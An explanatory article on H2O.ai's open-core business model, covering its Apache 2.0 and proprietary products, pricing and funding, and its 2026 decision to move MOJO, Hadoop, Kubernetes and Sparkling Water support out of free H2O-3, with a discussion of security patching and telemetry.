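# H2O.ai's open-core business model and its licensing choices

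## What H2O.ai gives away and what it sells

H2O.ai is a software company in Mountain View, California, that makes tools for building predictive models and for running language models. It gives some of these tools away with their source code and sells others. Its oldest free product, H2O-3, and one of its paid products, Driverless AI, are both AutoML software, which automatically trains, tunes and ranks many predictive models on a table of data. Anyone may download H2O-3, change its code and build it into a product for sale, but Driverless AI needs a licence key to run.

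A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default might start with a table that lists past loans and whether each was repaid. An example on H2O.ai's product page, *H2O-3*, handles this kind of task in seven lines of Python. The user loads the table, names the column to predict and sets a time limit, sixty seconds in the example. H2O-3 fits several types of model, including gradient-boosted trees, random forests and generalised linear models, and combines some of them into ensembles. It then prints a leaderboard ranking the models by how well they predict rows held back from training.

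Driverless AI automates more of the work. It derives new input columns from existing ones, a step called feature engineering, and produces charts that help explain the resulting model. Arno Candel, H2O.ai's chief technology officer, dates the product to 2017 in *Building the World's Best Open-Source Large Language Model* (2023). A free trial lasts 21 days. After that, according to an older edition of the manual's *Driverless AI License* chapter, a customer needs a valid licence for both the program and its scoring pipelines, the exported code that makes predictions on new data. The licence requirement therefore covers the daily use of a finished model as well as its development.

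H2O.ai was founded in 2012. It had 60 employees in 2016, according to *Scalable Machine Learning in R with H2O* (LeDell, 2016). Its chief executive is Sri Ambati, and its customers are mainly large organisations in banking, insurance, telecoms and government. The supplier directory of IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator, lists customers including Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Progressive Insurance, AT&T, Singtel and the US National Institutes of Health, and puts H2O.ai's total funding from investors at $256 million. Commonwealth Bank is also an investor. The directory entry closely follows H2O.ai's own publicity, so its broader figures (20,000 organisations, more than half of the Fortune 500) are best read as company claims. These figures also do not separate paying customers from organisations where someone once installed the free software.

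### Apache 2.0 and open core

Nearly everything that H2O.ai gives away carries the Apache 2.0 licence, a permissive licence that lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the work, including inside closed products. According to Open Hub, a directory of open-source projects, people who pass the software on must include the licence and the copyright notices and state what they changed. They get no right to the owner's trademarks, so a rival could sell a product built on H2O-3 but could not call it H2O. They also cannot hold the authors liable if the software fails.

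Under the licence, each contributor also grants users the right to use any of its patents that its own contribution would otherwise infringe. A user who sues anyone for patent infringement over the software loses that grant. The patent grant matters a good deal to a company that builds on other people's code, because a copyright licence alone would leave it open to a patent claim from the firm that published the code.

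Both grants are perpetual and, apart from the lawsuit clause, irrevocable, so H2O.ai cannot take back the rights to a version it has already published as long as users keep to the conditions. It can still publish the next version on other terms, leave parts out of it, or stop publishing altogether. The licence also does not oblige anyone to fix old versions.

Open core is a business model in which one company publishes a usable base product as open source and sells proprietary additions to it. Proprietary here means usable only on terms set by the owner, normally for a fee and without the right to copy or change the code. H2O.ai's clearest example is *H2O LLM Studio*, a free program with a graphical interface for fine-tuning language models, that is, for training an existing model further on chosen data. The company also sells a closed-source Enterprise edition. Both editions use the same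 core training code, as H2O.ai explains in its *FAQs*. The paid edition adds:

- a full programming interface for automation
- storage for models and datasets that several users can share
- tools for generating and cleaning training data
- an agent that searches for good training settings

One person with a graphics card can do without most of this. A department of thirty people probably cannot.

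Other companies divide free and paid features in a similar way. Langfuse's *License keys* page describes a free edition with all the core features and a paid key that unlocks audit logs, finer-grained roles and data retention rules.

Open core is easy to confuse with other ways of earning money from open-source code. Red Hat largely sells support alone. The code in its Linux distribution is open source, and customers pay for tested builds, updates and help. Under dual licensing, customers pay for different terms on the same code. Oracle offers the MySQL database free under a copyleft licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source, and sells a commercial licence to firms that do not want to do so. Dual licensing depends on the free terms being inconvenient for some buyers. Apache 2.0's terms rarely are, so a company that uses it needs something extra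 to sell.

H2O.ai has not relicensed H2O-3. In 2026 it announced that it was removing several components from the free edition, while the rest stayed under Apache 2.0. HashiCorp, by contrast, moved its infrastructure tool Terraform from an open-source licence to the Business Source License in 2023, and outside developers continued the last open version as OpenTofu. The Business Source License is a source-available licence, which lets people read the code but restricts what they do with it, so it falls outside the usual definition of open source. MariaDB wrote it for its database proxy MaxScale, limiting production use of each version for a few years, after which that version became open source.

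### The main products

The years below are those of the first release or of the public code repository.

| Product | Year | Function | Licence | What the user pays for, and current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2O-3 | 2014 | Trains and ranks predictive models | Apache 2.0 | Nothing; active |
| Sparkling Water | 2014 | Runs H2O-3 inside Spark, a system for processing data on many machines | Apache 2.0 | Nothing up to version 3.46.0.6, where the free edition is frozen; Spark support continues in H2O-3 Secure |
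| Wave | 2020 | Builds web apps and dashboards in Python or R | Apache 2.0 | Nothing; not archived, code changes as late as March 2026 |
| LLM Studio | 2023 | Fine-tunes language models | Apache 2.0 | Nothing; active. The Enterprise edition needs a paid licence |
| h2oGPT | 2023 | Private chat with documents, on the user's own machine | Apache 2.0 | Nothing; archived |
| Danube | 2024 | Small language models | Apache 2.0 | Nothing |
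| Mississippi | 2024 | Small models that read images and documents | Apache 2.0 | Nothing |
| Driverless AI | 2017 | AutoML with feature engineering and explanations | Proprietary | Running the program and its scoring pipelines |
| H2O AI Cloud | 2021 | Platform that bundles the company's tools | Proprietary | Use of the platform, at a negotiated price |
| h2oGPTe | 2023 | Document search, research and AI agents for organisations | Proprietary | Use of the platform |
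| H2O-3 Secure | 2026 | H2O-3 with production components, access controls and support | Proprietary | A subscription |

H2O.ai's free products differ in how actively they are maintained, which the licence column does not show. LLM Studio is still active, with 93 changes by ten people over the year to autumn 2026, according to the Ecosyste.ms *awesome-llama* index of code repositories. The same index lists h2oGPT as archived, meaning read-only, with two changes in its last recorded year. h2oGPT depended heavily on one developer, Jonathan McKinney, who made about four fifths of its 7,276 changes.

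In *h2oGPT*, Candel, McKinney and colleagues (2023) presented the project as a suite of open-source code for language models and an alternative to commercial systems, with their risks of biased, private or copyrighted material. H2O.ai's flagship is now h2oGPTe, a proprietary platform. The timing suggests that the company moved its effort from the free product to the paid one, although no public record shows that this is why h2oGPT was archived. Anyone may still copy the h2oGPT code and continue developing it.

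Danube and Mississippi are families of models, not programs. Apache 2.0 covers their weights, the numbers that training produces, but that license alone does not settle whether the models count as open source.

H2O.ai's paying customers buy a platform more than a single program. *What is Enterprise h2oGPTe?* describes a system that answers questions with citations and can run on a customer's own servers, including air-gapped ones, which have no internet connection. *Enterprise h2oGPTe* also includes H2O.ai's "Super Agent", a layer that directs other AI agents. Customers can run the software themselves or have H2O.ai run it, and H2O AI Cloud offers the same choice. The listing for H2O AI Cloud on Amazon's AWS marketplace gives no public price, and buyers have to request a private offer, so it is hard for an outsider to judge how much moving from free to paid costs.

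H2O-3 Secure is the newest item in the table and the one closest to its free counterpart. H2O.ai describes it in *H2O-3* as the same code and programming interfaces with added features. It includes packages for running H2O-3 on Hadoop and Kubernetes, which manage work across many machines. It can also score data inside databases such as Oracle and Teradata using MOJO files, H2O.ai's format for trained models. Customers also get single sign-on, role-based access, automatic model documentation, support with guaranteed response times, and patches for publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities (CVEs). The security controls are aligned with the High baseline of FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, but the company notes that H2O-3 Secure is not certified. The certified product is a government version of H2O AI Cloud.

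The free edition of H2O-3 includes Flow, a browser notebook that lets people use the software without programming. The paid edition, H2O-3 Secure, has shipped without Flow since version 3.48, according to H2O.ai's *Release notes*. Scripts may well carry over unchanged, but an analyst who works in Flow loses that interface by moving to the paid edition.

H2O.ai also recommends different uses for the two editions. Its page for the free edition, *H2O-3*, describes the software as "designed for self-managed and experimental workflows" and steers production users towards Secure. This is sales advice with no legal force. Apache 2.0 allows production use, including for a bank's live credit decisions, but a firm that runs free H2O-3 this way has to handle patching, access control and paperwork itself.

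### Recipes and Steam

Two smaller projects fit the open-core label badly. The first is the collection of Driverless AI add-ons that H2O.ai calls recipes. A recipe is Python code that adds an algorithm, a way of transforming data, or a scorer, which is the measure used to choose the best model.

H2O.ai's *Build your own custom recipe tutorial* uses the F-score as an example of a scorer. The F-score combines precision P, the share of a model's alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of real cases that it catches:

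F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Driverless AI comes with versions of the F-score for β = 0.5, 1 and 2, and a user can add one for β = 4 as a recipe. A larger β gives more weight to recall, so a bank that would rather check many innocent payments than miss one fraud might want the β = 4 scorer. The tutorial mistakenly recommends it to people who care more about precision.

The recipes in H2O.ai's public repository carry the Apache 2.0 licence, although Driverless AI, the program they extend, is proprietary. Users can load the whole collection by entering the repository's address, according to the *Custom Recipe Management* instructions. They can keep recipes they write themselves private or submit them to H2O.ai for the public collection, where each recipe must pass acceptance tests.

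Driverless AI reverses the usual open-core model, with a closed core and open-source recipes that add to it. The recipes' licence lets a developer take an algorithm out of a recipe and use it in unrelated software. But the code follows Driverless AI's conventions, and running it as a recipe requires a Driverless AI licence. Outside contributions therefore make a paid product more useful, while the free H2O-3 gains little from them directly. The open recipes are weak grounds for calling Driverless AI partly open source.

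The second project is Steam, an early tool for building predictive models on shared clusters of machines and deploying them. H2O.ai opened Steam's repository in 2016, and Ecosyste.ms records its licence as the AGPL, version 3, a strong copyleft licence. Anyone who modifies the software and lets others use it over a network must offer those users the modified source code. H2O.ai also invited users to contact it about a separately licensed version, an arrangement close to the dual licensing that MySQL made familiar.

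The code last changed in April 2019, and the repository is now archived. H2O.ai directs visitors to *Enterprise Steam*, a commercial product that requires a licence key. Anyone who wants to maintain the old code can still do so under the AGPL.

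## Why a company would give its software away

H2O.ai pays engineers to write H2O-3 and then lets anyone, competitors included, use the result for free. The commercial case for doing so rests on four claims:

1. Free software reaches data scientists more cheaply than salespeople do.
2. The organisations that employ them need things that individuals do not.
3. Regulated firms, such as banks and insurers, will pay for automation, model documentation, access control and support.
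4. Rivals cannot easily sell the same additions.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If the free software spreads but employers need nothing more, H2O.ai has many users and no income. If employers would pay for additions but a rival can sell them the same ones, the rival earns the money without paying to develop the free product.

Ambati, the chief executive, does not expect the free software to earn money by itself. He said in a May 2020 interview that open source "is not a business model", according to SiliconANGLE's *H2O.ai enlists data science community to combat COVID-19 and boost economy* (2020).

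### Free software as advertising

*Free Software and Open Source Business* (Ghodsi, Dadgar and colleagues, 2019) compares how two other open-source companies began making money. Ali Ghodsi runs Databricks, which grew out of the open-source data system Spark, and Armon Dadgar co-founded HashiCorp, the maker of Terraform. Ghodsi called open source a "lead gen machine", meaning a steady supply of possible customers. Buyers already knew Databricks as the creator of Spark when its sales staff arrived. Even so, Databricks had revenue of only one million dollars three or four years after its founding.

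H2O.ai's early growth fits this account. In November 2015 the company counted 5,000 businesses and 35,000 individuals as users, according to *H2O.ai raises $20m series B* (Aslett, 2015), an analyst's report for 451 Research. The company had 55 employees then, most of them engineers. In BigDATAwire's *People to Watch 2019* (2019), Ambati said that one of the surprises of the job was the size of the "ecosystem" a small team can build.

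Employees can also adopt free software such as H2O-3 without going through the purchasing department. A reviewer on Software Advice, who worked at a drug company with more than 10,000 employees, praised Driverless AI in 2019 but called its licence fee "a hurdle in any grassroots initiative".

Giving the software away did not remove the need to sell it, however. In August 2015, 27 of the 3,000 companies using H2O.ai's software were paying clients, just under 1%. Three months later, Aslett put the rate at 1–2% and partly credited a new marketing group. H2O.ai then raised $20 million, largely to hire more people in sales, marketing and support. It has not published what it spends to win a customer, so the claim that free software is a cheaper way to win them is plausible but unproven.

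### What employers need

Dadgar's rule was that HashiCorp would give away features that solved technical problems and charge for those that solved organisational ones, such as role-based access, audit logs and compliance with security standards. A hobbyist working alone loses nothing under this rule, because they have no colleagues whose access they need to control.

H2O.ai makes some of its sales to users of its free software. In *AI & ML Platforms*, a post on the company's blog, Friedman (2020) wrote that many H2O-3 users buy support as they prepare to put models into production. She recommended Enterprise Steam to firms where several teams share one installation and need to keep it secure.

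Driverless AI does not fit Dadgar's rule. In BigDATAwire's *Keeping the Big Picture In Sight at H2O World* (2019), Candel, the chief technology officer, named automatic feature engineering as the product's main difference from H2O-3. Feature engineering is a technical matter, and a lone data scientist could use it as well as a bank could, so Dadgar would presumably have given it away. H2O.ai instead charges for something that individuals want too, betting that only their employers can afford it.

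Candel's second argument was about the work that remains after a model is finished, which he compared to "shipping the space shuttle". A customer using the model in production needs the software to run on different hardware, connect securely, handle data from many places, and keep working when a third-party library fails.

There is decent evidence that regulated firms pay for this, though most of it comes from H2O.ai. Its named customers include several banks and insurers. *H2O.ai*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, attributes about 40% of the company's revenue to financial services but gives no source. In its AWS Marketplace listing for *H2O.ai Driverless AI Latest 2.0 (BYOL)*, H2O.ai tells buyers in regulated industries that explaining a model matters as much as its accuracy.

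H2O.ai's standard terms make customers solely responsible for obeying the law. The terms also bar customers from using AI features to run systems whose failure could cause death, injury or catastrophic damage. The examples include "high-risk financial" decision-making, which is an odd restriction for a supplier to banks. A separately negotiated contract takes precedence over the standard terms, and a large bank would probably insist on one.

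### From support contracts to platforms

Until late 2017 H2O.ai earned most of its money from support contracts, according to BigDATAwire. Ambati later told SiliconANGLE that customers of a very good product can look after themselves. A product that is hard to use needs a lot of services, he said, and services are hard to scale. He gave the example of Hadoop, the open-source system for storing and processing large datasets. A company that depends on support contracts therefore loses income as its software improves.

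Driverless AI gave H2O.ai something else to sell. In its funding announcement, *H2O.ai Raises $40 Million to Democratize Artificial Intelligence for the Enterprise* (2017), the company pitched the product to businesses without "a team of talented data scientists". Buyers were meant to compare the licence fee with the high salaries of scarce experts. By May 2020, Ambati said, closed-source products brought in most of the company's revenue.

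The cloud platform followed in 2021 and brought larger sales. With it, H2O.ai also returned to selling services, which Ambati had thought hard to scale. Finextra reported that Commonwealth Bank of Australia agreed to offer H2O AI Cloud to its whole organisation, including business users. The bank also got a dedicated H2O.ai team to build new AI tools inside the bank full time. H2O.ai sells similar help to others through AWS Marketplace. *H2O.ai AI Transformation* starts with two to four weeks of interviews and data review, after which the company's engineers spend six to eight weeks building and deploying models.

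h2oGPTe, from 2023, reaches people who never build a model. The US National Institutes of Health uses it for an internal assistant that supports more than 8,000 employees, according to H2O.ai's press release *H2O.ai Accredited by IMDA Singapore for Enterprise Generative AI Solutions*. This stretches the original argument. A data scientist who likes H2O-3 is a natural advocate for Driverless AI, but an agency shopping for a document assistant may never have heard of H2O-3. For h2oGPTe the free software probably helps more as a reputation than as a source of leads.

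### Driverless AI's terms and price

The free trial of Driverless AI is for internal evaluation only, according to an undated copy of the *H2O.ai Driverless AI Evaluation Agreement*. Users may not run the software in production or use it to help with a competing product. The software may contain a routine that stops it from working after a time, and the agreement limits H2O.ai's liability to $100.

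Paying customers are covered by the general end-user agreement listed on H2O.ai's *Legal* page, unless they have negotiated their own. A subscription lasts one year by default and renews automatically unless either side gives 60 days' notice. The price rises by 5% at each renewal unless H2O.ai announces a different increase. When the subscription ends, the customer must stop using the software and delete its copies within 30 days. Because the scoring pipelines also need a licence, a bank that stops paying may have to replace models it already uses to make decisions.

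The agreement also forbids customers to use the software for comparisons or benchmarking, or to publish any results. The trial agreement has no such explicit clause, although it describes the trial as a confidential relationship. Dataiku, a competitor, also forbids users of its free edition to disclose benchmark results, but H2O.ai goes further by banning the comparison itself. Anyone may test H2O-3 and publish the scores, so the restriction protects only the paid software. It also makes it hard for outsiders to learn how much better Driverless AI is than the free alternative.

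H2O.ai gives no list price for Driverless AI, and customers on AWS bring a licence bought elsewhere. The firmest public figure comes from a British reseller, Jumping Rivers. Its Digital Marketplace listing, *H2O.ai Driverless AI Licences*, offers licences to government buyers at £5,000 a unit a month. That is £60,000 a unit a year, but the listing does not define a unit.

Other published prices are less reliable. Sacra gives $6,900 a year for an entry-level enterprise subscription and a minimum of $200,000 for AI Cloud, again without a source. The software directory SelectHub reports an AWS listing that starts at $720,000 a year for a bundle of eight graphics processors, or "roughly $225,000" per processor. But $720,000 divided by eight is $90,000, so at least one of those numbers is wrong.

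### Users, investors and revenue

H2O.ai's best-known figures are 20,000 organisations and 2 million data scientists. The table shows the history of both numbers, using Aslett for 2015, BigDATAwire for 2018 and H2O.ai press releases, including *H2O.ai Named 2020 CB Insights AI 100*, for the other years. All the counts originate with the company.

| Date | Organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
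| November 2015 | 5,000 | 35,000 |
| November 2017 | 12,400 | 100,000 |
| 2018 | 18,000 | 200,000 |
| March 2020 | 20,000 | "hundreds of thousands" |
| January 2026 | 20,000 | 2 million |

The number of organisations has not changed in almost six years, while the number of individuals has multiplied. Either nearly all new users work at organisations already on the list, or H2O.ai stopped updating one of the figures. The company defines neither figure. Friedman described the 20,000 as users of free H2O-3, but the 2026 release links the figure to "open-source technology" in general. It calls the 2 million a "community", which might include people who only joined a meetup.

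Aslett recorded 100 businesses using the software in May 2015 and 3,000 in August. A thirtyfold rise in three months seems more likely to reflect a change in how users were counted than actual growth.

The funding is easier to establish. Nearly all of the $256 million came in by the end of 2021, most of it in three rounds:

- **2017:** $40 million, in a round led by Wells Fargo and the chip maker NVIDIA
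- **2019:** $72 million, led by Goldman Sachs
- **2021:** $100 million, led by Commonwealth Bank, at a valuation of $1.6 billion before the new money, according to SiliconANGLE (2021)

All four of H2O.ai's lead investors were also customers, as Commonwealth Bank's *CBA partners AI leader* (2021) and the other funding reports show. This overlap goes back at least to 2015, when Capital One and the insurer Transamerica were both investors and customers.

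A bank's investment in a company whose product it uses is a good sign, because the bank has first-hand experience of the product, but it also makes the bank a less independent source. FinTech Futures' *US cloud AI platform H20.ai raises $100m in Series E round* reported that Commonwealth Bank's chief data officer was to join H2O.ai's board. In a 2026 release, H2O.ai credits its software with helping the bank cut scam losses by over 70%, but doesn't explain the method or the period. Commonwealth Bank (2025) later announced an investment in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, so its stake in H2O.ai doesn't mean that it relies on H2O.ai alone.

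H2O.ai is privately held and its revenue is not public. A made-up example shows what the revenue depends on. Suppose that 1% of the 20,000 organisations pay, and that they pay $250,000 a year on average:

20,000 × 1% × $250,000 = $50 million

If only 0.5% pay, 100 customers remain and revenue falls to $25 million. The engineers who maintain the free product still cost the same. To get back to $50 million, H2O.ai would have to charge each customer $500,000 or find another 20,000 organisations to use the free product. The 1% rate is close to the real rate in 2015, when the company mostly sold support, but the average payment is invented and the present rate is unknown.

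If the number of organisations really has not changed since 2020, the company can grow only by persuading more of them to pay or by charging each one more. In that case, the move from support contracts to bank-wide platforms makes sense.

### Rivals and other objections

In 2019, Dadgar was confident that nobody could do much with a copy of HashiCorp's code. He expected customers to prefer dealing with the company that wrote it and controlled its future. OpenTofu, a fork of HashiCorp's Terraform maintained by outsiders, has since tested that belief. Ghodsi also had a mixed experience with Spark. In 2015, established vendors began selling it and presenting themselves as the Spark company, though he thought they only packaged it.

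The claim about rivals is true of H2O.ai in a narrow sense, because a competitor has no right to the code of Driverless AI or h2oGPTe but can write its own equivalent. Microsoft, Google and Amazon include machine learning in cloud services that many of H2O.ai's customers already pay for, and DataRobot and Databricks sell competing platforms.

A common objection is that AutoML is now ordinary, and even H2O-3 includes it. Aslett warned in 2015 that machine learning was becoming one part of broader analytics packages and that H2O.ai underestimated the threat. H2O.ai can fairly reply that its customers also pay for explanations, deployment, support and the option of running everything on their own machines. But in making that reply, it gives up its 2017 sales pitch that the automation itself was worth the fee.

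Another objection is that most users never pay. An extra download costs H2O.ai almost nothing, so non-paying users are a problem only if too few others pay. In Stanford eCorner's *Monetizing Open-Source Projects* (2024), Ghodsi says an open-source company needs "two home runs": a free project that spreads everywhere, and then a proprietary product that adds as much value again. H2O-3 was plainly the first, but without revenue figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether Driverless AI or h2oGPTe was the second.

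The hardest objection to answer is that a better free product weakens the paid one. Ambati conceded that this was true of support contracts. One reply is that the two products can share parts, as when H2O.ai was building H2O-3 into Driverless AI in 2019 so that better free algorithms would improve the paid product too. Dadgar's rule offers a second reply, because improving an algorithm doesn't give a bank an audit log. But both replies assume that the free edition lacks something a firm needs in production, and for years H2O-3 provided everything a firm needed there.

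## How the line between free and paid moved in 2026

In the summer of 2026 H2O.ai announced that it would remove the MOJO runtime, Hadoop support, Kubernetes deployment and Sparkling Water from the free edition of H2O-3, starting with version 3.46.0.12, and continue them only in the paid edition, H2O-3 Secure. Firms use all four to put models into production, so the free edition would no longer include everything a firm needs to do that.

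The announcement dates from the last ten days of July, since it cites a J.P. Morgan report on software flaws, Cembalest's *Patchmageddon* (2026), as new that month, and the report is dated 22 July. Version 3.46.0.12 did ship and is available on PyPI, the public archive of Python packages. On 14 August, the security company Snyk's listing, *h2o@3.46.0.12*, described it as one day old, so free users had roughly two to three weeks' notice. H2O.ai had already presented the paid edition, H2O-3 Secure, in July, but the press release launching it came eleven weeks after the removal, on 29 October according to the product page *H2O-3*.

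### One bank, four components

Suppose an analyst at a bank uses free H2O-3 on one server to train a model that predicts which borrowers will default. This step has not changed. But the bank keeps its loan applications in Spark, spread over many machines, and wants a prediction for each one every night.

The analyst exports the model as a MOJO file. The MOJO runtime, a library, reads this file and uses an applicant's details to return a probability of default, without an H2O server. Sparkling Water connects H2O-3 to Spark, so the bank can apply the model to a whole Spark table at once. According to PyPI's *Sparkling Water integrates H2O's Fast Scalable Machine Learning with Spark*, the bank can also train new models there and score data with models from Driverless AI.

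Hadoop and Kubernetes matter once the loan table outgrows the analyst's server. Hadoop support lets H2O-3 train one model across several machines in a Hadoop cluster. Kubernetes deployment also does this, on clusters that run software in containers, self-contained packages that run the same way on any machine.

H2O.ai promised that the free edition would keep:

- the Apache 2.0 licence, for future releases too
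- AutoML and the full library of algorithms
- the Python and R clients, and the programming interface behind them
- use on a single machine
- every earlier release, at the same address and with the same checksum

The bank can therefore keep training for free, but it needs a subscription for current, supported versions of the tools it uses to run the model in Spark. H2O.ai says on its product page that "Nothing you built on H2O-3 changes". That is true if the bank subscribes, but part of its nightly job can stop working if it upgrades its free copy without a subscription.

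H2O.ai also said it would work to support students, academics, non-profits and individual data scientists who need any of the four components, and invited them to write to it. It published no terms for this support, so they depend on the company's goodwill.

### What the August release still contains

It is hard to tell what H2O.ai removed when it removed the MOJO runtime. According to *Productionizing H2O*, a chapter of the manual, an exported model needs only one library in production, h2o-genmodel.jar. *Wrapping MOJOs using the H2O MOJO API*, a section of a Packt technical handbook, identifies that same file as the download for the MOJO runtime. Yet Sonatype's *h2o-core*, an entry in an index of Java packages, shows that the free core of version 3.46.0.12 still depends on the matching version of h2o-genmodel. H2O.ai almost certainly still publishes the library, since other developers could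 not build on the core without it.

The company may have meant a different library. According to its product page, scoring in Secure runs on the same MOJO runtime as Driverless AI, and the last free package for scoring in Spark contained both h2o-genmodel and a second runtime called mojo2, according to Sonatype's *sparkling-water-scoring_2.12*. Or H2O.ai may have stopped supporting h2o-genmodel for production use while leaving it in the product. In either case, the bank's engineers could probably write their own Spark program around h2o-genmodel, which runs in any Java environment, but they would lose the ready-made connection and H2O.ai's help with it.

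H2O.ai also has not made clear whether it deleted source code or only stopped publishing packages. It described removing the components from its "open-source distribution channels", which most naturally means downloads. The manual's *Telemetry* chapter, written for 3.46.0.12, still explains what happens when a user starts H2O-3 on Hadoop, so some Hadoop code may remain in the free edition, or one manual may cover both editions.

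Users can probably still train models across several machines for free, but only by connecting the machines by hand, without the Hadoop and Kubernetes packages that made this easy. H2O-3 was designed for such training, and *Welcome to H2O-3*, the introduction to the user guide, describes a core that spreads data and calculations across a cluster. That core is still free, and so are the algorithms that run on it, which Sonatype's *h2o-algos* lists under Apache 2.0 in version 3.46.0.12. But H2O.ai promises community support only for "single-node and local clusters", and counts multi-node deployment among the features of Secure. A firm that depends on free training across several machines should test it before upgrading.

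### Patching terms and telemetry

Along with the removals, H2O.ai set out what maintenance free users can expect. It will release fixes for critical or actively exploited flaws as soon as it has them, and other security fixes in its normal patch releases. New features will reach the free edition after a delay that H2O.ai did not specify.

These terms are more useful than a promise only to keep the licence, which would not oblige H2O.ai to fix anything. But they let H2O.ai leave a flaw until the next scheduled release if it is neither critical nor known to be under attack, and many serious flaws fall into that group. For example, Snyk's listing for 3.46.0.12 describes a high-severity flaw that lets an attacker switch on a disabled feature for importing models as Java code, and then run their own code on the server. In mid-August no version of the free package had a fix.

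Version 3.46.0.12 also introduced telemetry (automatic reports about how people use the software), which is off by default. If a user turns it on, H2O-3 sends a short message at startup and may send more for actions such as training a model or downloading a MOJO. According to *Telemetry*, each message contains the software version, the operating system, a temporary session number and the time. It may also name the algorithm and give a rough range for the size of the table. Clusters of up to 16 machines report exactly how many machines they have.

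H2O.ai says it never collects code, data, column names, file paths or usernames. Its server receives the sender's internet address, as any server would, and may use it to estimate a rough region and for "network attribution", which normally means identifying the organisation or provider behind an address. That information would be valuable to a sales team, but the company rules out using telemetry to find sales leads and says it does not store the addresses. Firms can turn telemetry off by setting DO_NOT_TRACK=1, which overrides every other setting.

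The telemetry might eventually show H2O.ai who uses what, which the company did not fully know when it announced the removals. It called the four components less vital to most of the community, but in the same post it asked users what they were scoring with MOJO in production. The data will still be incomplete, because few people turn on telemetry that is off by default, and users on locked-down bank networks are probably the least likely to.

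### Does patching explain the change?

H2O.ai mainly cited the cost of security. Hadoop and Spark integrations bring in many third-party libraries, which bring in others, and a vulnerability published in any of them has to be addressed within a limited time. The company counted about 40,000 new CVEs worldwide in 2024 and 46,000 in 2025, and about 50% more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier.

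It also borrowed a figure from Cembalest's report. As of May 2026, according to J.P. Morgan's summary, Anthropic had reported 530 high and critical vulnerabilities to the maintainers of affected software, who had patched only 75, or 14%. The backlog had grown by 2 November, when Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities of all severities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. Some of those reports were surely too recent to have been fixed. The numbers are good evidence that maintainers in general are overwhelmed, but they don't measure H2O.ai's own workload.

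H2O-3's own history supports the company better, because it shows that keeping third-party libraries secure is tedious, never-ending work. Version 3.44.0.1, from October 2023, included thirteen security changes, each of which upgraded or dropped a third-party library. One replaced Hadoop libraries that had high and critical vulnerabilities. A year later, a customer complained through H2O.ai's support desk that the product contained an old text-handling library with a critical flaw.

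Removing the four components takes away only part of it, however. Several of the thirteen changes concerned libraries that H2O-3 needs anyway, such as Jetty, its web server. And some of the worst flaws were in code that H2O.ai wrote itself:

- **CVE-2023-6038** was a missing authorisation check in H2O-3's programming interface. It exposed files on the server to attackers who had not logged in, according to Vumetric's *Vulnerabilities > H2O*. H2O.ai responded in version 3.46.0.1 with an option to restrict which files H2O-3 can read and write.
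- **CVE-2025-10769** affected the function that imports tables from a database. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10769* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records a public exploit and no reply from H2O.ai to the early warning.
- **CVE-2026-3960** was in the same import function. H2O.ai had blocked dangerous settings for one type of database, MySQL, but an attacker could switch to another, PostgreSQL, and run any code on the server without logging in. GitLab's *CVE-2026-3960* (2026) rates it critical and lists version 3.46.0.9 and everything before it as vulnerable.
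- **CVE-2026-8751** was in the code that loads saved models. Again a public exploit existed, and again H2O.ai did not answer the warning, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8751* (2026).

None of these flaws came from Hadoop, Spark or Kubernetes. When H2O.ai released 3.46, it said in *H2O-3 Blogs* that many vulnerability reports are based on the assumption that H2O-3 is open to the internet, whereas users should always run it behind a firewall. That is sound advice, but a firewall does not stop an attacker who is already inside the bank's network.

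The patching argument is weakest for the MOJO runtime. If the runtime is h2o-genmodel, a firm needs only that library to score a model, so there are few dependencies to maintain. The mojo2 library has needed at least one security upgrade, in 2023, but H2O.ai names Hadoop and Spark as the heavy burdens. It makes more sense to see the MOJO runtime as something paying customers want.

The argument as a whole also has a problem, because H2O.ai still has to patch all four components to sell them in Secure. The deadlines it mentions come from US government rules, security audits and customer contracts, which are obligations to paying customers. Dropping the free versions saves some testing, publishing and unpaid support, but most of the patching remains. The change mainly gives more firms a reason to help pay for that work. This is a respectable reason for an open-core company to move a feature,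 and H2O.ai partly acknowledges it when it writes that the components belong in a "dedicated production tier".

### Staying on the old version

Users who built on the free components can fairly object that H2O.ai encouraged them to do so. The manual presented MOJO as the way to put models into production, and a bank may have years of scoring jobs that depend on it. H2O.ai replies that nobody has to upgrade. A firm can pin its systems to version 3.46.0.11, so that they keep installing that release, and everything will run as before.

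A firm that pins version 3.46.0.11 also keeps its security flaws. H2O.ai published the version on 22 May 2026, and before the next one replaced it, Sonatype's *h2o-core 3.46.0.11* (2026) listed 14 known vulnerabilities, one critical and 11 high. The firm has to patch them itself or rely on its firewall. Pinning is reasonable for a researcher reproducing an old result, but a bank under regular security audits might be able to use the version for only a year.

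A firm can also fork the code, since nobody can withdraw the Apache 2.0 rights to a published version. The fork's maintainers would then take on the dependency work that H2O.ai describes, without its subscription income. Maintaining only h2o-genmodel might suit a small group of users. Maintaining the Hadoop and Spark connections would take several engineers, and a company that can spare them can probably afford Secure.

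The *Change Log* lists the last free release of Sparkling Water on 18 November 2024, twenty months before H2O.ai announced that it had frozen the free edition. For Sparkling Water users, the announcement mostly confirmed that no more updates were coming.

### How users responded

Very little public reaction is on record. H2O.ai invited replies in GitHub Discussions or by private email, but no large protest, petition or widely used fork had followed by early December 2026. The reason is unclear. Users may not mind, or may not have upgraded yet, and the firms with the most at stake tend to raise such concerns with their account managers.

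H2O-3 is still well known among developers. Snyk's *h2o* listed 7,467 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and about 2,030 copies of the repository in early 2026. Ecosyste.ms had earlier counted 6,710 stars. People rarely remove their stars, so the totals reflect past interest better than present use.

Free releases have slowed considerably. The *h2o* page on piwheels, which tracks Python packages for the Raspberry Pi, lists 23 releases in 2019, 12 in 2023 and 6 in 2024. There were three in 2025, including one in November that Snyk records. Every free release since March 2024 has belonged to the 3.46 series. CRAN, the main archive of R packages, was further behind. In August 2026 it still offered version 3.44.0.3, from December 2023. H2O.ai was putting less into the free product well before it removed anything.

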